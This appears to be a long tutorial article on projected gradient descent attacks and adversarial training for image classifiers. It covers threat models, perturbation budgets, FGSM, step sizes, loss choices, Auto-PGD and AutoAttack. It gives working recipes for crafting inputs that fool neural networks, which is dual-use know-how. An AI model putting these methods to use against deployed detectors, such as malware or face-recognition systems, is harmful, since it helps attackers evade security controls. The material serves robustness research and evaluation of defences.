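# PGD attacks, adversarial training and the assumption of white-box access

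## Adversarial examples and the parts of a threat model

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training is a defence that trains the network on such altered inputs, usually ones found with PGD. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and most of it assumes white-box access, which means the attacker can read the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore calculate which changes to an image will raise the model's error fastest.

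Researchers were studying how spammers evade text filters as early as 2004, as Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*. Two groups independently developed gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), wanted to get malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what image networks had learned when they found that barely visible changes to an image could alter the predicted class. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a one-step attack fast enough to run during training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models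 Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated the attack and training as a single optimisation problem and used PGD for the attack. PGD was not new by then, since the pseudocode that Biggio and colleagues gave in 2013 already includes the projection step.

### One loss, two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A neural network computes its answer using adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. Its last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

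The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It converts the logits to probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog. The probability of cat is about 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If a change to the picture swaps the first two logits, the probability of cat falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.33 and the prediction becomes dog.

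Training and attack work on the same loss but adjust different things. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) set the two side by side in their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*:

- Training: choose θ to minimise L(θ, x, y), with the data fixed.
- Attack: choose a perturbation δ, from some allowed set, to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with θ fixed.

Each problem has its own gradient, a list of derivatives. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and training takes small steps against it. The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing the weight gradient, also produces the input gradient with little extra computation.

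A linear model shows why the input gradient is useful to an attacker. Suppose the model's score is the sum of each weight times its pixel value, over n values, and the attacker can move every value by at most ε. The best attack shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that this changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.031 the score changes by about 96 times the average weight, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically add up to only about twice the size of a typical weight. Deep networks are not linear, and how much of their weakness this argument explains is a separate question, but chosen changes also affect them much more than random ones do. Szegedy and colleagues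 added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations computed for that kind of network reduced accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of the strength.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is x′ = x + δ, where the perturbation δ lies in the allowed set and the model's prediction on x′ differs from the true class y.

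Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term, reports in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no agreed definition. He prefers a looser one that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small or the attempt succeeds. That definition includes his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, because he looked for a setting that would confuse the model. Most technical work still requires a small change, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) includes that requirement in its definition. The narrower definition has the practical advantage that anyone given x, x′ and the limit on the change can check whether the attacker stayed within it.

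### Goal and capability

The limit is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is trying to do, what it may change and what it knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these goals, capabilities and knowledge, and treats the threat model as part of the defence because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. If the designers never said which changes they meant to resist, they can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope, and a critic can claim to have broken the system by giving it a picture of something else.

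The attacker's goal is usually either untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class chosen by the attacker. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to get past a face-recognition camera into a building has to be mistaken for a specific person with access, not just a random stranger. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so resisting untargeted ones is the stronger claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) nevertheless uses targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack there could succeed by making the model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which has little bearing on security. Biggio and Roli instead call an attack "targeted" when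 it aims at particular inputs, and "error-specific" when it aims at a chosen wrong class.

Capability is usually a distance. The attacker may pick any x′ within distance ε of the original, and the set of all such inputs is a norm ball. Two norms account for most of the work:

- ℓ∞: the largest single entry of δ, ignoring sign. The ℓ∞ ball contains every image in which no pixel value has moved by more than ε.
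- ℓ2: the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ2 ball limits the total change and lets the attacker decide how to spread it.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. A common ℓ∞ budget for small colour images is 8/255, which Jung and Szyller (2026) still use in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change each pixel's red, green and blue values independently by up to 8 steps in either direction. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A red value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, because values below 0 are not valid.

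This limit keeps changes small to the eye, but it still allows up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values. The ball around one small image therefore holds about 10^3780 images, too many for anyone to check. An ℓ2 ball has a different shape. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one colour value by 127 steps and leave the rest alone, or move all 3,072 by about 2 steps each. Moving every value by the full 8 steps would take an ℓ2 budget of 1.74. Neither ball contains the other, so robustness inside one does not establish robustness inside the other.

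A threat model needs to bound how much an attacker can change the image, because an attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The model would correctly answer "dog", but the test would record an error because the original label was "cat". Athalye and colleagues use this as a sanity check on attacks. With unlimited distortion, an attack should reduce any classifier's accuracy to 0%, and an attack that can't do so is faulty. Carlini and colleagues add that an unconstrained attacker need not change the image at all, since it could flip bits in the stored weights or plant a backdoor in the model.

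Goodfellow gives the bound ε a second purpose. Labelling every altered image by hand would be slow and expensive, so researchers assume that an image altered by no more than ε keeps its original label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, whether or not humans can see the alteration. He also says bluntly that the norm ball is a toy game for basic research and a poor model of real attackers. Malware authors, for instance, care whether the altered program still works, which can't be determined by counting the changed bytes.

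### Knowledge

White-box access means the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence, including the weights, and so can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker cannot see the weights and can at most send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between.

Papers define all three words differently, and the differences can matter a lot. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes the training data in white-box knowledge, as do Biggio and Roli. Carlini and colleagues require only complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The narrower definition is enough for PGD, because the input gradient depends only on the network, the loss, the image and its label.

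The term "grey-box" is used even less consistently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, uses it for an attacker who has the architecture but not the weights. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses it for one who has the architecture, the weights and the training data, and lacks only the defence added on top. Only the second attacker can compute exact gradients of the undefended network. Mądry and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the rough architecture and the training set, which many others would call grey-box. Goodfellow advises ignoring the label and checking what access the paper grants: whether the attacker can send test inputs, and whether it sees probabilities or only the winning class.

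In Jung and Szyller's version of white-box access, the attacker acts at inference time, after training has finished. It can read the model's architecture, parameters, defence, loss function and gradients, but cannot alter the training data, the training procedure or the learned weights. NIST lists control of the model, the training data and the test data as separate capabilities. Tampering with training data is poisoning, a different attack with its own defences.

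Some defences make a random choice each time they run, such as shifting the image by a few pixels before classifying it. Under the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker knows the distribution of that choice (for example, that every shift from 0 to 4 pixels is equally likely) but not which shift the next run will use. Carlini and colleagues accept this as a fair secret because the defender draws a new one each time. They reject a fixed secret, such as one random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

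An attacker's knowledge and capability are independent parts of a threat model. An attacker who has every weight but a budget of ε = 0 can compute the exact input gradient but can't use it, because the ball contains only the original image. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but may submit any picture can change the prediction by submitting a picture of something else. Biggio and colleagues separated the two in 2013 by comparing an attacker with perfect knowledge to one who had to train a substitute classifier on similar data, with both held to the same maximum distance from the original input.

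### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget. If a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 900, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Many papers instead report attack success rate, which Jung and Szyller define over only the inputs that the model initially classified correctly. In this example, it is 300 out of 900, or 33%, rather than the 40% given by subtracting robust accuracy from 100%.

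A network's accuracy under attack depends on the threat model as much as on the network, so a figure quoted without the attack leaves out most of the information. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the real one.

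Robust accuracy has to be reported together with clean accuracy, which defences often lower. Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet classifier with a defended one that was less accurate on ordinary images, and calculated that the defended model was the better choice only if about 7% or more of its inputs would be adversarial. He added that the break-even point was uncertain, since a smarter attack could reduce either model's accuracy under attack. Measured robust accuracy is generally an upper bound, because a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under another. Only a proof covering the whole norm ball can rule that out, and certified accuracy is based on such proofs.

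## How a PGD attack is run

A PGD attack keeps the weights θ fixed and looks for the perturbation in the norm ball that raises the loss most:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. The loss of a deep network rises and falls irregularly across the norm ball, so no formula gives the maximum. PGD starts somewhere in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, returns to the ball if the step leaves it, and repeats.

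The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly inaccurate, because the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues justify the name by describing the method as descent on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and uses "proximal gradient ascent" instead.

### The loop

In pseudocode, with step size α, T steps and R starts:

```
for r = 1 to R:
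    δ ← random point in the norm ball           # random start
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    for t = 1 to T:
        loss ← L(θ, x + δ, y)                   # forward pass
        g ← gradient of loss at x + δ           # backward pass, θ fixed
        δ ← δ + α · direction(g)                # step
        δ ← project(δ, ε)                       # back into the ball
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x               # back to valid pixels
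        if prediction(x + δ) ≠ y: return x + δ  # success
return "no adversarial example found"
```

For an ℓ∞ attack, the random start draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε. Without it, every run would follow the same path from x, so restarts would be pointless. The basic iterative method, described in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), uses the same loop but always starts at x.

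This version stops at the first error, which is enough for measuring accuracy. Many implementations run all T steps and test only the last image, which can miss a success because a later step may move the image back into the correct class. Keeping the best image found so far avoids this problem with almost no extra computation.

### Which way to step

The loss is close to linear over a short distance. If g is the input gradient at the current point, a small step s changes the loss by about g·s, the sum of gᵢsᵢ over all pixel values. The attacker wants the step of size α that makes this sum largest, and that step depends on the norm used to measure its size.

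Under ℓ∞, the only condition is that no entry of s exceeds α in size, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. As with a linear model, the best step moves every value by the full amount, with the gradient now supplying the signs:

s = α · sign(g)

and it raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. A pixel value with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because under ℓ∞ moving it uses up nothing that another pixel could have used.

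Under ℓ2, all the values draw on one shared budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·s ≤ ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, with equality only when s points the same way as g. The best step is

s = α · g / ‖g‖₂

and it raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂. Here a value with a large derivative does move further.

Neither formula depends on the overall size of the gradient. This helps because a raw gradient can be thousands of times smaller on an image that the network classifies confidently than on a borderline one, so no single multiplier would suit both. Mądry and colleagues say they use the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose, and they normalise their ℓ2 steps for the same reason. Cevher points out that the sign version is not strictly projected gradient ascent, which would add a multiple of g itself.

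### Projection and clipping

To project a point onto the ball is to replace it with the nearest point of the ball. Both common norms have a simple formula:

- ℓ∞: cut each entry of δ off at −ε and ε, so δᵢ becomes min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).
- ℓ2: if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, multiply the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Otherwise leave it alone.

The ℓ∞ projection changes only the entries that went too far. The ℓ2 projection shrinks every entry in proportion and keeps the direction.

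The attack then clips each pixel value to the range 0 to 1. This can't push the image back out of the ball, because the original value was already in that range and clipping can only move the altered value towards the original. In the ℓ∞ case, projection and clipping together keep each pixel value between a lowest and a highest permitted level, and Kurakin and colleagues write both limits into a single formula.

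Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the point in a way the optimiser's update doesn't account for. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried two alternatives. The first was to put the clipping inside the function being optimised, but the search could get stuck because the derivative was zero for any value well past the limit. The second was to write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and search over w. With a good objective function, the choice of method made little difference to the quality of the adversarial examples.

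### One step: the fast gradient sign method

With a single step of size ε from the original image, the loop reduces to

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With a single step of size ε from the centre of the ball, PGD is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It needs no projection, because the step ends on the boundary of the ball.

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst point in the ball exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% of the digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

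On deep networks the linear approximation holds only near x, but FGSM computes the gradient once and uses its entire budget in a single step. Mądry and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network that classified 95.2% of unmodified images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 32.7% and PGD reduced it to 3.5%. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM roughly halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tried, but larger budgets added almost nothing until ε passed 32/255. Their iterative attack reduced accuracy further with less visible changes.

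### A worked example

Suppose an "image" has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and the model computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. A positive score means the image is classified correctly. For the original image (0.5, 0.2), the score is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15, takes steps of 0.1, and starts from the original point. The loss can be any function that falls as the score rises. The score rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1) everywhere, and each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.1.

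| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After step one | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| After step two, before projection | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| After projection | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Step one ends exactly on the decision boundary. Step two crosses it but leaves both values 0.2 from where they began. This exceeds the budget of 0.15, so the projection brings each value back to that distance. The score there is still negative, so the attack has succeeded.

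Because the model is linear, we can check the result with algebra. The weights are w = (2, −1), so ‖w‖₁ = 3, and the lowest score anywhere in the ball is 0.3 − ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so PGD found the true worst case. By the same formula, no ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 0.1 could bring the score down to zero.

An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.15 fits inside the ℓ∞ ball but excludes its corners, including the one PGD reached, which is about 0.21 from the original in straight-line distance. The lowest score in the ℓ2 ball is 0.3 − ε‖w‖₂ = 0.3 − 0.15 × √5, or about −0.035, at roughly (0.366, 0.267), so the attack still narrowly succeeds. At that point x₁ has moved twice as far as x₂ because its weight is twice as large in magnitude. Sign steps projected onto the ℓ2 ball would move both values equally and bring the score no lower than −0.018, so the step should match the norm.

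### Steps, step size and restarts

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published code with *mnist challenge*, a public contest to break one of their networks. The code has one setting each for the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the random start and the loss. The budget is part of the threat model, but the attacker chooses the other four settings. Poor choices make a network look more robust than it is.

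The step size and number of steps have to be chosen together. Under ℓ∞ the ball is 2ε wide in every coordinate, so an attack whose steps add up to less than 2ε isn't guaranteed to cross it. In the worked example, suppose a random start had put the attacker in the far corner of the ball, at (0.65, 0.05). Two steps of 0.1 would reach only (0.45, 0.25), where the score is 0.15 and the model is still correct. A third step would reach the worst case.

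Mądry and colleagues turned this into a rule. For tests of 100 steps at various budgets, they set the step size to 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. For T steps, the same rule gives 2.5ε/T. They did not always follow it. Their 40-step attack on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, used steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for a total of 1.33ε. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, or 5ε in total. Kurakin and colleagues could use a smaller total because they started at the original image, only ε from the boundary. With steps of 1/255, they took 10 steps at ε = 8/255 and 20 at ε = 16/255.

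Steps that are too large confine the attack mostly to corners of the ball. An ℓ∞ step of 2ε, for example, sends every value with a nonzero derivative to one edge of its range. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts the fixed step size among PGD's main weaknesses and introduces a variant, Auto-PGD, that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The paper also found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, so running an attack for 1,000 steps is weak evidence that it was strong.

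Restarts help because different starting points can lead to different local maxima. An image usually counts as broken if any start breaks it, so adding starts to an existing set can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the compute for an attack is roughly proportional to the number of steps times the number of starts.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of both settings on an adversarially trained MNIST network with ε = 0.3. The network classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly.

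| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

All five rows describe the same weights and the same perturbation budget. Going from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts multiplied the computation by 50 and caused the network to misclassify about 390 more of the 10,000 test digits. Those digits were already vulnerable, but the smaller attack had failed to find a way to change their class. The lowest accuracy is therefore the best estimate of the network's robustness. On the contest network, which had similar training, 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy from one start and 89.62% from 50 starts. By 2021, outside researchers had reduced it to 88.00%.

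The standard settings fail much more badly for some networks. Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied defences that made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without making the network robust. They recommend an exhaustive search over combinations of PGD's settings, with many random restarts.

### Targeted attacks

The attack so far is untargeted. To make the model output a chosen class t, the attacker computes the loss as if t were the correct label and steps downhill:

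x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Projection and clipping stay the same. Kurakin and colleagues set the target class t to the one the network assigned the lowest probability for the original image, to avoid trivial confusions between similar breeds of dog.

Targeted steps are also useful to an attacker who doesn't care which error results. Aiming at a particular class changes the gradient and therefore the attack's path, which may lead to an error that the untargeted attack missed. On Mądry's MNIST network, a targeted attack with 40 steps and one start left 92.7% accuracy, half a point less than the untargeted attack left with the same settings. An attacker can also aim at each wrong class in turn and succeed if any attempt works, which takes nine times as much computation on a ten-class problem.

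### Cross-entropy or margin

Cross-entropy is the default loss, but it measures something slightly different from what the attacker wants. It depends on the probability of the correct class, whereas an error depends on whether some other class has overtaken it. Cevher gives an example with four classes. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the attacker can reach either of two perturbed images:

- The model gives dog 0.49 and cat 0.51. The prediction is wrong, and the cross-entropy is 0.71.
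- The model gives dog 0.26, with 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the other classes. The prediction is still dog, and the cross-entropy is 1.35.

An attacker maximising cross-entropy would prefer the image that the model gets right.

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares logits directly. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, it is

(largest logit among the other classes) − z_y

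The margin m is positive exactly when the model is wrong. With only two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + eᵐ), which increases with m, so the same image maximizes both losses. The two losses can rank images differently only when there are at least three classes.

Rounding can also leave PGD without a usable gradient. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the earlier cat picture's logits of 4, 3 and 0 are all multiplied by 1,000, the prediction is the same, but the probability of cat is now so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1 and the other two as 0. The gradient is then zero in every pixel, and PGD has no direction to follow. The margin goes from −1 to −1,000, but the sign of its gradient doesn't change. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which nearly every gradient entry was zero for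 this reason, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Carlini and Wagner originally preferred the margin for a different reason. Their attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen class, by minimising the size of the change plus a constant times an objective function. They compared seven objective functions on MNIST. With projection, the attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.11 using cross-entropy and 3.41 using the margin. They attribute the gap to the constant, because no single value of it worked well throughout the search with cross-entropy. PGD has no such constant, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

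The evidence on which loss makes PGD stronger is mixed. Croce and Hein ran a version with momentum against 43 defended models, and average robust accuracy was lower with the margin loss (50.42%) than with cross-entropy (54.84%). On Mądry's MNIST network, cross-entropy was the stronger choice, with robust accuracy of 93.2% after 40 steps from one start, compared with 94.0% for the margin loss. A careful evaluator runs both attacks and counts an image as robust only if neither succeeds.

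### What each step requires

Most of the loop needs no access to the inside of the model.

| Step | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Random start, projection, clipping | The original image and ε |
| Loss value | The label and the model's probabilities or logits |
| Input gradient | The architecture and the weights |
| Step | The gradient, α and the choice of norm |
| Check for success | The label and the predicted class |

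Only the backward pass requires access to the weights. It computes the gradient layer by layer, using the weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass, so in practice the attacker runs both passes on a private copy of the model. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or take it from a substitute network, without changing the rest of the loop. The finished adversarial example is an ordinary image that anyone can submit without special access.

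### Attacks that skip the projection

Projection is cheap for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but less convenient for the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes and has no closed-form projection. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, test a family of methods that never leave the ball. At each step, a Frank–Wolfe attack finds the point v of the ball where the linear approximation of the loss is highest, and moves part of the way there:

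δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1

A weighted average of two points in the ball is also in the ball, so no projection is needed. For ℓ∞, v is ε·sign(g), which is the FGSM perturbation. For ℓ1, v puts the whole budget on the one pixel value with the largest derivative.

Their experiments cover only the ℓ1 case. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy and an ℓ1 budget of 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe steps lowered accuracy to 92.08% and changed fewer than three values per image on average. Ten steps of their PGD lowered it only to 94.19% and took about a hundred times as long. But a PGD attack that lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points is a weak baseline. It spread its tiny budget over nearly all of the 3,072 values, whereas the best linear step under ℓ1 changes just one. The comparison supports using Frank–Wolfe to make sparse changes quickly, but not replacing a well-tuned PGD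 with it under ℓ∞ or ℓ2.

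## Whether PGD is the strongest gradient-based attack

Another attack might find more errors than even a carefully tuned PGD. Mądry and colleagues argued that no gradient-based attack would do much better, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means using only loss values and gradients. If they are right, a network that withstands a thorough PGD attack will also withstand other gradient-based attacks, so an evaluator can skip them.

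### The loss-landscape study

The loss has many peaks inside the norm ball, so earlier researchers considered finding the highest one intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues instead measured how much the peaks differ. They took five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both a normally trained and an adversarially trained network.

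For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, but the runs reached different peaks. Their endpoints were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For a small colour image with a budget of 8/255, that is about 1.4 in ℓ2 distance, or 40% of the distance between opposite corners. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two peaks. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from there would have moved away from them.

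### From the study to the conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker using only input gradients will not find significantly better local maxima of the loss than PGD does. They compared this restriction on the attacker to the one in cryptography, where a cipher counts as secure if no attacker can break it in time polynomial in the key length, even though an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. They limited the attacker's optimisation method instead of its running time because nearly all machine learning relies on first-order methods and the computational complexity of many of its problems is poorly understood.

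The analogy is loose. The cryptographic limit covers every polynomial-time algorithm, known or not. An attacker restricted to loss values and gradients could still check every image in the ball if it had unlimited time. The conjecture therefore also needs a limit on computation, which Mądry and colleagues don't specify.

Their observations are also much narrower than the conjecture. They used PGD for every search, so they showed that PGD gives consistent results on ten images, but not whether other methods would do better. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. If 1 in 33,000 random starts had led to such a maximum, 100,000 starts would have had a 95% chance of finding it. But the region of starting points that lead to a maximum can be wide in every direction and still contain a far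 smaller share of the starts than that. In 3,072 dimensions, a box 99% as wide as the ball contains only about 4 in 100 trillion random starting points.

Similar losses don't guarantee similar outcomes, because cross-entropy can be higher on an image the network classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows two such images, both made from the same original with a budget of 8/255. In a small study of clothing images, Durgule found that adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves under PGD even though their robust accuracy differed substantially.

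### Auto-PGD and the fixed step

Croce and Hein tested PGD much more broadly, on about 50 published defences. They suspected that its failures came from the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and designed a replacement for each.

Large steps let Auto-PGD explore the ball at first, and smaller ones then let it climb a nearby peak. It begins with steps of 2ε. On a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

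- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After each halving, the attack returns to the best image it has found. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 steps and five starts. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, less than a percentage point lower than under the fixed-step version that most often did best. Replacing cross-entropy with their new loss lowered Auto-PGD's average to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step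 size. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where fixed steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think that those networks' gradients give poor directions for the attack, and that such large steps work as an informed random search.

### Vanishing gradients and the logit-ratio loss

Cross-entropy can fail on very confident networks because rounding wipes out its gradient, and the formula for that gradient shows when this happens. If p_i is the probability of class i and z_i is its logit, the input gradient is

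∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summing over the wrong classes i

In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer stores p_y, the probability of the correct class, as exactly 1 once the other probabilities sum to less than about 3 in 100 million. With two classes, this happens when the gap between their logits is just over 17. The gradient term that would lower the correct class's logit then becomes zero. At much larger gaps, the other probabilities also round to zero, and so does the whole gradient.

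Since scaling up the logits can cause this without making a network any more robust, Croce and Hein wanted a loss that ignores scale. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the cat picture with logits 4, 3 and 0, the DLR loss is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = −0.25. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss is still −0.25. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network is correct, and is positive only when the network is wrong. For a correctly classified image, the denominator makes the loss higher when the top two logits are close and the third is well below them.

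The margin loss also avoids the rounding problem. But in Croce and Hein's tests, attacks using it left some networks with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using DLR did, and they never outperformed the DLR attacks by more than 5 points.

Atzmon and colleagues' (2019) CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradients were almost all zero, shows how much the loss can matter. The network classifies 81.30% of unmodified images correctly. PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 78.94% at every step size Croce and Hein tried, which would make the network look almost invulnerable. Ordinary PGD with the margin loss and steps of ε/4 reduced it to 40.28%. Changing the loss was enough to fix the attack, and PGD's steps and projection were not at fault.

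### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined their two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss makes a separate run of 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes. On a ten-class problem this covers every possible error.
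- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary, using a linear approximation of the boundary. It also aims at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes in square patches of the image, reads the network's scores, and keeps a change if it improves the attack's objective. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

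The public leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2021) that the attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three networks, as the percentage of test images still classified correctly.

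| | Mądry, CIFAR-10 | Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | Mądry, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 87.14 | 81.30 | 98.53 |
| Originally reported robust accuracy | 47.04 | 43.17 | 89.62 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 79.67 | 90.57 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.28 | 41.16 | 90.57 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75 | 40.73 | 93.69 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 47.99 | 88.56 |
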